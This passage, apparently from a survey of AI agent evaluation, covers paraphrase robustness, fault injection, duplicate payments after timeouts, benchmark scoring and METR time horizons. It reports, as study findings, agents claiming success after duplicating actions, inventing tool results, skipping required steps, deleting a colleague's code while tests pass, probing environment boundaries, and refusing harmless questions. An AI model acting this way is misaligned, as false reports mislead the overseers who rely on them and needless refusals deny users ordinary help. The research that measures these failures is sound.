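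In a further experiment on 50 coding tasks, Raj and colleagues paraphrased each instruction three, six or ten times in succession, and accuracy fell gradually. They say the meaning was preserved at every stage, but they also list subtle shifts in meaning as a risk of paraphrasing. Each rewrite could have dropped a detail, so paraphrasing errors may explain some of the decline.

Wording can also change behaviour that a success rate doesn't measure. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes 80 runs in which two small models worked without a set goal in a simulated public-service setting. Most of their habits, such as spending much of the run exploring, persisted under every rewording of the instructions. But rewording reduced one model's probing of the boundaries of its environment from 2.7–3.7 turns per run to 0.0–0.1. A safety tester who used only one of those wordings could have concluded that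 the model probed often or hardly at all, depending on the wording.

### What the robustness ratio hides

Suppose rewording the tasks lowers one agent's success rate from 20% to 18% and another's from 90% to 81%. Both agents have a robustness ratio of 0.9, but out of 100 tasks, the first completes two fewer and the second nine fewer. The first agent's failure rate rises only from 80% to 82%, while the second's nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%, so anyone who has to deal with the failures will notice the change in the second agent far more.

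The same thing happens with real agents. In tests by Kim and colleagues, realistic requests lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 53.9% to 45.9% and MiniMax M3's from 34.1% to 30.1%. The ratios of the new score to the old are close, at 0.85 and 0.88, but DeepSeek V4 Pro lost twice as many percentage points.

Dividing by the original score is still useful because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a weak model can look robust in percentage points simply by having less to lose. On Toolathlon, their alterations lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 7.9 points (from 32.0% to 24.1%) and Hunyuan-3-High's by 7.7 points (from 16.0% to 8.3%). These drops are almost equal in points, but Hunyuan-3-High lost about half of its original score and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about a quarter.

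But the ratio is unstable when the original score is low. Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks per benchmark, so Hunyuan-3-High's score of 16% means it completed four. One more success on the original tasks would have lowered its ratio from 0.52 to 0.42, and one fewer would have raised it to 0.69.

The cap at 1 biases the ratio slightly downward. If rewording has no effect on an agent, chance will push the uncapped ratio above 1 about as often as below it, and the cap lowers only the values above 1. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the capped ratio would average 0.98, so an agent that is insensitive to wording would seem slightly sensitive.

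A ratio of 1 also doesn't show that wording is irrelevant. An agent might solve 60 of 100 original tasks, then fail 15 of those and solve 15 others after rewording. Its accuracy is still 60%, but the result changed for 30 tasks. Agreement measures, like the one Raj and colleagues use, would detect this if the evaluator also allowed for variation between identical runs.

The simplest remedy is to publish both accuracies next to the ratio. Readers can then work out how many fewer tasks succeed, the percentage drop in accuracy relative to the original, or how much failures increase.

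### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, is the largest recent test to combine repeated runs with varied prompts. It tested 18 models on 544 easy questions about counting, colours, positions, word puzzles and simple logic, grouped into 136 families of four. Each model answered every question six times, each time in a single turn and without tools, so the results describe models, not agents. They are still relevant to agents because an agent relies on the same basic skills at every step.

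The main score is the probability that 16 runs, four on each question in a family, all succeed. Kelly and colleagues estimate the probability that all four runs on a question succeed (pass^4), multiply the estimates for the four questions, and average over families. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single runs correctly but averaged 85.8% on the 16-run score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored lowest, at 18.6%. Small differences in average accuracy became large ones on the 16-run score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single runs and 29.4 points behind on the 16-run score.

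Nearly all the models gave a correct answer in at least one of the 16 runs for every family. This is a very low standard, because one correct answer to any of the four questions meets it. Meeting it doesn't show that a model could answer all four.

#### Why 97.8% becomes 92.4% and not 70%

GPT-6.2 Astra's single-run accuracy was 97.8%. If every run had the same independent chance of success, all 16 would succeed about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). The observed figure is 92.4%, so the failures must be concentrated in a small number of questions.

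The table's fourth column adds an intermediate case. It uses each model's measured pass^4 on single questions and assumes only that failures on the four questions in a family are independent.

| Model | Single-run accuracy | All 16 succeed, if every run has the same independent chance | All 16 succeed, if only the questions are independent | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
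| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

For the three stronger models, most of the difference between the third column and the observed score disappears once the calculation allows for some questions being harder than others, which leaves little that could be due to the families. Kelly and colleagues found that, for the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on just one question and answered the other three correctly on all six runs. A model can therefore pass one version of a task and still fail a closely related version every time.

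Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest came from questions it failed on only some runs. The split varies by model. GPT-6.2 Astra fails at least one of four runs of a question 2.5% of the time and all four 2.1% of the time, so most of its failures are consistent. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures are 47.4% and 16.4%, so chance plays a much larger part.

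Most wrong answers (73%) were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. A language model classified the errors, and a second model agreed in 84% of cases. The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on families without images and 64% to 89% on families with them. More reasoning helped mainly with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its 16-run score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

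An agent that can enlarge an image or count letters with a program might avoid some of these errors, but one that works from screenshots could make them at any step.

#### How far the scores can be trusted

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel had failed it, and they preferred failures that would look absurd to a person, so the questions do not represent everyday requests. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions had been collected, so the questions were not chosen for those models' own failures. The selection still favoured the kinds of question that models tend to get wrong, and scores on ordinary requests of similar difficulty would probably be higher.

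Choosing questions that models fail also favors faulty questions, because a wrong answer key makes every model fail. In an audit, Kelly and colleagues removed 115 of the 251 families that had passed their check with human volunteers, for reasons such as ambiguity, wrong answers and variants that changed the task. Losing nearly half shows how hard it is to write fair variants. Any remaining faults matter most for the top-scoring models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, whose whole shortfall is equivalent to about ten families. In one family that passed the audit, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, possibly because they share a weakness or because the reviewers missed an error.

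The members of a family also differ in their pictures and correct answers, not just their wording. In one family, the model is shown one of four pictures of coloured lettering and asked for the colours of the second letter of each word, the third letter of each word, every vowel, or the second consonant of each word. A model may fail one member because its picture is harder, and different models tend to fail the same member of a family, which supports this explanation. The 16-run score therefore measures reliability across similar tasks and can't show how much of a shortfall is due to wording.

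Refusals count as failures, which mostly affects Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of runs, and its score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if those refusals counted as correct. Kelly and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't refuse harmless questions. Counting refusals as failures is fair for someone who needs an answer, although a refusal is easier to notice than a wrong answer.

There is also no human score to compare with the 92.4%, because no volunteer had to answer all four questions in a family four times each. The four volunteers tried only the first question in each family, once and without tools, and were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that remained in the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's single-run accuracy over all the questions was higher.

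## Breaking tools and changing the environment

Paraphrase tests change the user's request. Evaluators can also keep the request the same and change the agent's tools or environment. In fault injection, they make tools fail during a run. In an environment perturbation, the tools keep working, but their names, data formats or page layouts change.

By 1990, engineers were using fault injection to check that hardware and software could cope with failures. Netflix later used the idea on its live service, where a program called Chaos Monkey shut down servers at random to test whether the rest of the system kept working. Engineers call this practice chaos engineering. Aayush Gupta applied it to AI agents with ReliabilityBench, released in January 2026.

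### How fault injection works

The evaluator puts a small program, the fault injector, between the agent and its tools. Each time the agent calls a tool, the injector either passes the call on or returns a fault.

The evaluator first chooses the faults. Common ones are timeouts, server errors, authentication errors, incomplete or malformed replies, and rate limits, where a service refuses a call because it has received too many. The right response depends partly on how long the fault lasts. An agent can often get past a timeout by trying again, but retrying won't restore a revoked permission, so the agent may need to stop and tell the user.

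Evaluators also choose how often faults occur. They often set a probability per tool call, so agents encounter more faults on longer tasks. At a probability of 0.2, an agent that makes two calls has a 36% chance of encountering at least one fault, and an agent that makes ten has an 89% chance. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) used the same random seeds for every method it compared, so that no method had an easier set of faults by luck.

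After the run, the evaluator checks the final state, the agent's report and sometimes the steps it took. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) tested three older OpenAI models on a real installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. Each agent had to read some files, look for existing issues, create exactly one new issue, write a report and verify the result. In 318 of 1,879 runs, the agent left GitLab in the correct state but failed the full requirements, and in 311 of those it had skipped required reading. Skipping the files did no harm in this test because the prompt supplied the text of the issue and the report, but in a real incident the agent could have reported on files it had never opened.

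Accidental faults happen regardless of how much damage they cause, so testers can estimate how often these faults will make an agent fail by averaging results over randomly chosen ones. Attackers look for weaknesses and keep trying, so testers have to estimate the worst case, or the chance that at least one of many attacks succeeds.

### A timeout that hides a payment

Some faults hide whether an agent's action took effect. Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a flight. The agent holds a seat and calls the payment tool. The airline charges the card, but its reply never arrives, so the agent gets only a timeout. It would get the same timeout if the payment request had never reached the airline.

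A careful agent first looks up the customer's payments, finds the $300 charge, and confirms the booking. A careless agent calls the payment tool again, and the customer pays $600 in total. Both agents end with a confirmed reservation, so a grader that checks only the reservation will pass both.

| After the timeout, the agent… | If the payment had gone through | If it had not |
| --- | --- | --- |
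| pays again at once | customer pays twice | customer pays once |
| stops and reports the problem | customer pays once | customer never pays |
| checks, then decides | customer pays once | customer pays once |

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, observed Claude Sonnet 5 handle the same error correctly in one run and incorrectly in another. They asked it to send $200 to each of eight coworkers through a simulated payment app, and made the first payment return an error even though it had gone through. In one run, the agent checked its payments, found the $200 and paid the other seven people. In another, it paid the first coworker again. This emptied the app's balance, so the agent paid the last coworker with the user's card. The task's original grader passed both runs because it checked who received money and that each payment was $200, but missed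 the extra payment.

Checking first isn't always enough, because the first payment may still be in progress when the agent looks. The agent finds no charge and pays again, and then the first payment goes through as well. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no agent can avoid this by checking alone unless it knows how long a request can take. If a request is lost, the agent has to send it again to finish the task. A delayed request looks exactly the same to the agent as a lost one until it takes effect, so the agent will send that one again too.

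Li tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work, and asked them to perform each action exactly once. The table shows how often four of the models performed an action twice.

| Model | Checking can reveal what happened | First request still in progress | Network delivers the request twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
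| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |

The first column separates careful models from careless ones, but the last column hardly varies between models because the agent sees no error when the network delivers a request twice. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action, so they would rarely have alerted their users to the problem.

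The best remedy is a tool that accepts idempotency keys, which are unique codes that the agent attaches to its requests. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service doesn't repeat the action. When Li let agents attach keys to every action that could otherwise be duplicated, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Software that waited an hour before checking did less well, leaving duplicates in 16% of runs when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours.

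An agent's score on such a test therefore depends partly on how well its tools are designed, but the agent can still ask for help. When a tool offered no way to check, the strongest models asked a simulated human operator in 87% of runs and duplicated the action in only 13%. When they could check, they usually trusted what they saw and duplicated the action in 28% to 31% of runs.

An agent's reliability also depends on the software around the model. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Song Xu, 2026) replayed fixed model outputs through several versions of an agent's software while crashing it or sending requests twice. Simple versions repeated 117 of 200 actions, and a version with full safeguards repeated none. Switching off the step that checks, after a crash, what had happened caused no duplicates. But in all 100 tests where the crash followed an action, the software could no longer determine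 whether the action had taken place. Counting only duplicates would have missed this failure.

### Changing formats, web pages and code

A change to the environment keeps the task's meaning if a correct agent can still reach the same result with the same information. For example, a database might return its fields in a different order. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline tool normally returns a field called "flight_number", a departure time of "14:00:00" and the status "confirmed". After the change, it returns "flightNumber", "2:00 PM" and "CONFIRMED". The test also renames the parameters the agent fills in, such as "reservation_id", and translates them back before the tool runs, so the airline's database works as before.

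*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes a stricter version for agents trained on examples of tool use. The researchers replaced the names of actions with synonyms or meaningless labels, such as "z1" and "z2", and rejected any call that used an old name. An agent that had only memorized the names would fail, while one that had learned what each action does could adapt by reading the new instructions.

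Evaluators test agents that use a screen by altering what it shows. *StressWeb* (2026) describes web pages with resized text and rotated, displaced, hidden or decoy elements. *OpenApps* (2025) gave agents the same tasks in versions of an app that differed in fonts, colors and content. Success rates fluctuated considerably from version to version, which a benchmark with one fixed version of each app would not have shown.

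Code is easier to alter safely, because the evaluator can run it to check whether its behavior has changed. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes 14 kinds of rewriting, such as swapping the two branches of an if-statement or inserting code that never runs. The researchers applied each kind throughout three software projects with about 43,000 tests, and every test gave the same result as before. Tests can miss changes in behavior that they don't cover, but these results are still much stronger evidence than a language model's opinion that two requests mean the same thing. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a similar method for checking whether coding agents have memorized a benchmark. It rewrites the code around a bug without changing what the code does, so an agent can't rely on remembering the original.

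Some of these changes make the task harder even though its meaning stays the same. Two of the 14 rewritings add unused code containing a word from the bug report, so an agent that searches for that word will also find the decoy. A lower score on these two shows that decoys mislead the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent depends on a particular coding style.

### Why the Princeton scores are so high

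Rabanser and colleagues set the probability of a fault at 0.2 per tool call. Timeouts make up 30% of their faults, server errors 25%, rate limits 20% and network failures 15%. The rest are incomplete, malformed or empty replies. Whether the test introduced faults or changed formats, most models had a robustness ratio close to 1 on τ-bench and nearly as high on GAIA. *Key Findings*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's online summary, concludes that agents "handle genuine technical failures gracefully".

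The test was probably much milder than the failure rate of 0.2 suggests. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the injector itself retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that makes ten calls would have a 19% chance of seeing any error, compared with 89% without retries. In the accompanying text, the agent makes the retries, so the actual software may work differently.

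In the same pseudocode, the injector never executes a call that ends in an error, so retrying is always safe and the double payment from the flight example can't happen.

The format changes were also moderate. Rabanser and colleagues defined a severe level, which shortens "flight_number" to "flt_no" and "basic_economy" to "Y", but used the medium level for their results. On GAIA, one medium change wrote out a date, lowercased "Paris" and added "please" and "thank you", which is closer to rewording than to changing the environment. The tests also leave out larger disruptions, such as new versions of a tool's interface and changed document layouts.

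Harsher faults produce very different results. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) injected mostly permanent faults into tools that agents reached through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger of two open-weight models kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one. Even an excellent agent may be unable to finish a task when a tool is permanently broken, so the drop reflects both the loss of the tools and the agents' response to it.

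Lia and Dipta's test is a better guide, because the agent can always recover. They made one important action per task return an error that didn't show whether the action had taken effect. Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 83.1% to 64.4%, but Claude Fable 5.1 (96.6% to 96.2%) and GPT-6 Astra (90.8% to 91.0%) barely changed. The strongest models seem to handle a single unclear failure well, although these pass rates come from the original graders, which can fail to detect a double payment.

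A tool can also return a wrong answer without reporting an error. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents with 12 types of fault, including values that were a week out of date. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures occurred because agents confidently used incorrect data, a problem that a test made up mainly of timeouts and error messages would rarely expose.

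The near-perfect Princeton scores therefore reflect the test more than the robustness of the 15 models. Several of those models were older or weaker than the ones that lost a lot of accuracy in Lia and Dipta's test. There is separate evidence that the newest models recover from faults they can see and resolve.

### ReliabilityBench

Aayush Gupta combined repetition, rewording and faults in one measure, which he calls the reliability surface:

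R(k, ε, λ) = the average probability that all k runs of a task succeed, when the evaluator rewords the task with strength ε and injects faults at level λ

A headline score is the single point R(1, 0, 0), with one run, no rewording and no faults. Raising k, the number of runs, turns it into pass^k. Raising several settings together can reveal combined effects that separate tests would miss. For example, an agent may handle casual wording until a tool also fails.

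Gupta measured only a few points on the surface. He ran each of his 20 scheduling, travel, support and shopping tasks twice per setting, with three levels of rewording and two levels of faults. He tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two scaffolds, for 960 runs. He used another 320 runs to compare types of fault, for a total of 1,280. At the higher fault level, about 17.5% of tool calls failed or returned altered data.

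Gemini's fall from 96.9% to 88.1% on altered requests combines runs with and without faults, so it doesn't measure the effect of faults. Gupta also reports that the surface falls from 96.9% with neither stress to 84.0% with both. A decline is plausible, but the exact figures are unreliable because each point contains 80 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 80 gives either percentage.

Gupta also compared a simple scaffold, ReAct, with a self-reflecting one, Reflexion. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Reflexion also has the model review its failures and revise its approach. ReAct succeeded in 72 of 80 runs on the most heavily altered requests, compared with 69 for Reflexion. It also recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while Reflexion recovered from 35 of 52. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also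 reports that reflection alone doesn't make recovery reliable.

Sachin Gupta's GitLab experiments give clearer evidence that extra guidance can do harm. When an agent tried to finish too early, he sent it either a neutral reminder or a list of unfinished steps with advice. For GPT-4o mini, the advice lowered the success rate from 65.7% to 57.4%. In 20 cases, the agent succeeded with the neutral reminder but failed with the advice. In all 20 failures, it had hit a rate limit of one or five seconds and then given up, although its tools were still available. The advice had told it to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked.

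A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, also did worse with advice in one experiment. It lost 17 successes, all during bursts of server errors, and gained none. In a later experiment that used a revised recovery policy, it completed every recoverable case that had a known result, with or without advice.

In ReliabilityBench, agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits alone, compared with 77 for mixed faults, 78 for partial replies and 79 for timeouts. Aayush Gupta concluded that rate limits do the most damage because agents abandon the task when they should wait and try again. A difference of two to four runs is very little evidence by itself, but the GitLab runs show the same behavior.

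ReliabilityBench is most useful as a design for later tests. Gupta, its only author, worked on it independently while employed at HighLevel, a software company. Both models it tested were already old in January 2026, and the tasks were simple and artificial. His advice to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark goes beyond his data, in which even faults and altered requests combined lowered scores by about 13 percentage points.

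### Web, desktop and coding agents

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate web pages and phone apps on 207 everyday tasks. It added 42 kinds of interface noise, including pop-ups that cover a button, slow loading, incoming calls and inconsistent labels. Seven agents attempted the tasks three times with the noise and three times without it. Six used GPT-5.5 and one used Claude Opus 4.8.

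Noise lowered every agent's pass@3, the share of tasks it completed at least once in three runs. The relative drop ranged from 13.8% to 78.6%. Since most of the agents used the same model, much of this range must come from differences between their scaffolds and between web and phone tasks. The limit of ten steps per run may have made the drops larger, because closing a pop-up leaves one step fewer for the task. On the other hand, pass@3 doesn't change when an agent goes from three successes on a task to one.

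Other people may also edit a project while a coding agent is working on it. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) let an agent work on a task, saved its state partway through, and continued from that point twice, once as normal and once with a change, such as a colleague's edit, a different tool interface or a new goal. Because both continuations started from the same state, earlier differences between runs can't explain why only one of them failed.

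Huang and colleagues tested 17 agents on 120 scenarios, and each change could come at one of nine moments. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.4% of the normal continuations and 24.8% of the changed ones. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62.0% to 18.3%. Both drops are much larger than those of the same or similar models in Lia and Dipta's test of a single failed action.

A changed goal or a colleague's new code can require extra work, so the second continuation is often a harder task. The drops therefore don't measure robustness in the same sense as a test with new date formats. Huang and colleagues ensured that a valid solution always remained, but they required the agent to pass every applicable check, including whether it had preserved other people's work and relied on up-to-date evidence. All 17 agents scored zero on changes to tools and sessions and on tasks where earlier evidence had gone out of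 date, which may point to a shared weakness or to checks that are too strict.

At least some of the failures would matter to a real team. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, when a simulated colleague added a feature to the code. The agent used the feature at first but deleted it while finishing the fix, and all 39 of the task's original tests still passed.

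## Longer tasks: how reliability falls with length

Agents usually do worse on long tasks than on short ones, and a headline score averages over both. Researchers measure this decline against either the number of steps an agent has to take or the time a skilled person would need for the same task.

### How errors add up over many steps

The simplest model assumes that a task has n steps, that each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and that a single error ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability pⁿ. With a 99% success rate per step, it completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 90% of 100-step tasks, it would have to get 99.9% of its steps right.

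This is too pessimistic for agents that can repair their mistakes. A coding agent that breaks a function often sees a test fail and fixes the function. If the agent in the example repaired half of its errors, it would complete 61% of 100-step tasks, and if it repaired nine in ten, it would complete 90%.

Errors can also cluster, because an agent that starts from the wrong file may get every later step wrong too. Suppose an agent gets every step wrong in half of its ten-step runs and every step right in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 50%, so the formula predicts that about one run in a thousand will succeed, when in fact half do. So p should be the chance of getting a step right when all the earlier steps were right, which can be much higher than the average over all steps.

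Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested the formula on nine language models and four kinds of artificial task. In three of the tasks, the agent received a series of operations, such as updates to account balances or edits to a string. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time, so it couldn't plan the route in advance. A pⁿ curve fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error.

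The hidden-chain task is the closest of the four to an agent's real work, and the formula predicts its results poorly. According to the formula, the success rate at 16 steps should be the square of the rate at eight. The table compares this prediction with the results of the three models that did best at eight steps.

| Model | Success at 8 steps | Predicted at 16 steps | Observed at 16 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
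| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |

All the published rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 15 runs. Even with so few runs, chance can't explain a fall from 87% to 13% if the true rate was near 76%. A tester who stopped at eight steps would have badly overestimated Qwen2.5-72B's reliability on longer tasks. All nine models are well behind today's best, so the task lengths at which they fail are out of date.

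Mittal's projections for real benchmarks are less useful. Mittal projects 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks from an average per-step success rate of 61%. But a 61% rate compounded over eight steps gives 2%, and no single per-step rate gives both projected figures.

Mittal also tried to separate the effect of taking more steps from the effect of reading more text. Trimming the agent's history made success fall faster with length. Supplying all the operations in one prompt lowered success overall but left the rate of decline about the same. Mittal concludes that the steps themselves cause the decline. The trimming result doesn't rule out some harm from long histories, because trimming may also have removed information the agent still needed. Operators who trim histories to save money should still test how it affects success.

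### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its task set has about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which range from a second to more than 20 hours. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts an agent has a 50% chance of success. It measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

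To find the horizon, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a hypothetical agent with h = 10 hours and β = 1, the horizon at 80% success is 2.5 hours, because 1/p − 1 is 0.25. At 99% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, so the horizon is about 6 minutes. The table also shows a flatter curve and, for comparison, the step-by-step model with a constant chance of error per hour of human work.

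| Success rate | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 0.6 | Constant chance of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2.5 hours | 1 hour | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 67 minutes | 15 minutes | 91 minutes |
| 99% | 6 minutes | 17 seconds | 9 minutes |

Real agents have had fairly flat curves. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's time horizons for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.6.

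Both agents therefore failed more short tasks, and completed more long ones, than they would have with a constant chance of error. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others. The time a task takes a human is also an uneven guide to its difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours.

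The 80% and 50% horizons come from the same curve, so they are not fully independent, as one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors warns in a piece for METR. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. As a result, an agent that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

Results on easy tasks can distort the 50% horizon in the same way. METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this record was strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten it. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to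 100%.

### Measurements in 2026

By early 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the best agents precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

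METR has since built a harder set of tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as in METR's first report in March 2025. Faisal notes that most of the human times for the new tasks are again estimates. METR also added tasks that call for judgment, such as designing an evaluation for METR's own research, and its staff found none of the models' designs good enough to use.

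The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis counted people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it calculates task length.

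Horizons are much shorter on the work that AI companies give their own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how well coding agents do the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate to them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Success ranged from 79% for checks on training runs to 25% for complex coding on inference, the process of running a trained model.

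In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for this kind of work. Faisal gives these estimates as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam compares them with 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data through the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google, which would be about six hours instead of nine minutes.

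The exact size of the difference deserves little weight, because the comparison is between an extrapolation and records of messy work in which some requests may have been unclear or impossible. But large differences between kinds of work are normal. METR's follow-up research found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks.

The stricter success rate also doesn't seem to explain most of the gap. OpenAI's agents complete about half of tasks lasting two to four hours and 80% of tasks lasting about 16 minutes, so the stricter standard shortens their horizon roughly tenfold. It shortened Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's tasks by about the same factor. Real work therefore seems harder for agents than METR's tasks at both success rates, though these figures are rough.

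### *Beyond pass@1*

METR's curve combines all of an agent's runs, so it doesn't show how often repeated runs of a long task agree. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) studied length and repetition together. The researchers wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four lengths: up to 5 minutes of human time, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and more than two hours. Ten open-source models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs.

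| Measure | What it calculates |
| --- | --- |
| Reliability decay curve | Pass^k at each length of task |
| Variance amplification factor | How much pass rates vary across long tasks, divided by how much they vary across short ones |
| Graceful degradation score | The share of a task's parts that the agent completed, weighted by importance |
| Meltdown onset point | The first step at which the agent's use of tools becomes disorganized |

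The graceful degradation score gives partial credit, which helps when hardly any agents finish the longest tasks. One task asks an agent to fix software that makes too many database queries. The agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for reducing the queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact, and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent that finds the cause and reduces the queries but corrupts the data and fails the tests scores 0.60, while pass-or-fail grading would give it zero.

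By this measure, the decline depended heavily on the kind of work. The average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A likely explanation is that tasks that take people longer don't always take agents more steps. For example, merging several large files may take a person hours, but an agent may need only one short program. Khanal and colleagues recorded an estimated number of agent steps for each task because their pilot had shown that steps and human time can diverge. Operators therefore can't assume that a decline measured on software tasks applies to document processing.

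Some models also moved several places in the rankings between the 5-to-30-minute tasks and the longest ones. A scaffold with added memory either lowered partial-credit scores on long tasks or made no difference for each of the ten models.

The variance amplification factor was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the mid-performing ones. Khanal and colleagues call a high value a sign of capability, not instability. Much of this difference follows from how the factor is calculated, because it measures variation across different tasks, not across repeated runs of the same task. Suppose each model either always solves or always fails a given task, so that neither model varies from run to run. A stronger model that solves 95% of short tasks and 50% of long ones has a factor of 5.3, since its short-task results hardly vary. A weaker model that solves 50% and 10% has a factor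 of 0.4.

More surprisingly, the strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%. Khanal and colleagues define a meltdown as a change from coherent work, even if mistaken, to behavior such as looping, self-contradiction or invented tool results. They attribute the higher rates to the ambitious, multi-step strategies that the strongest models pursue.

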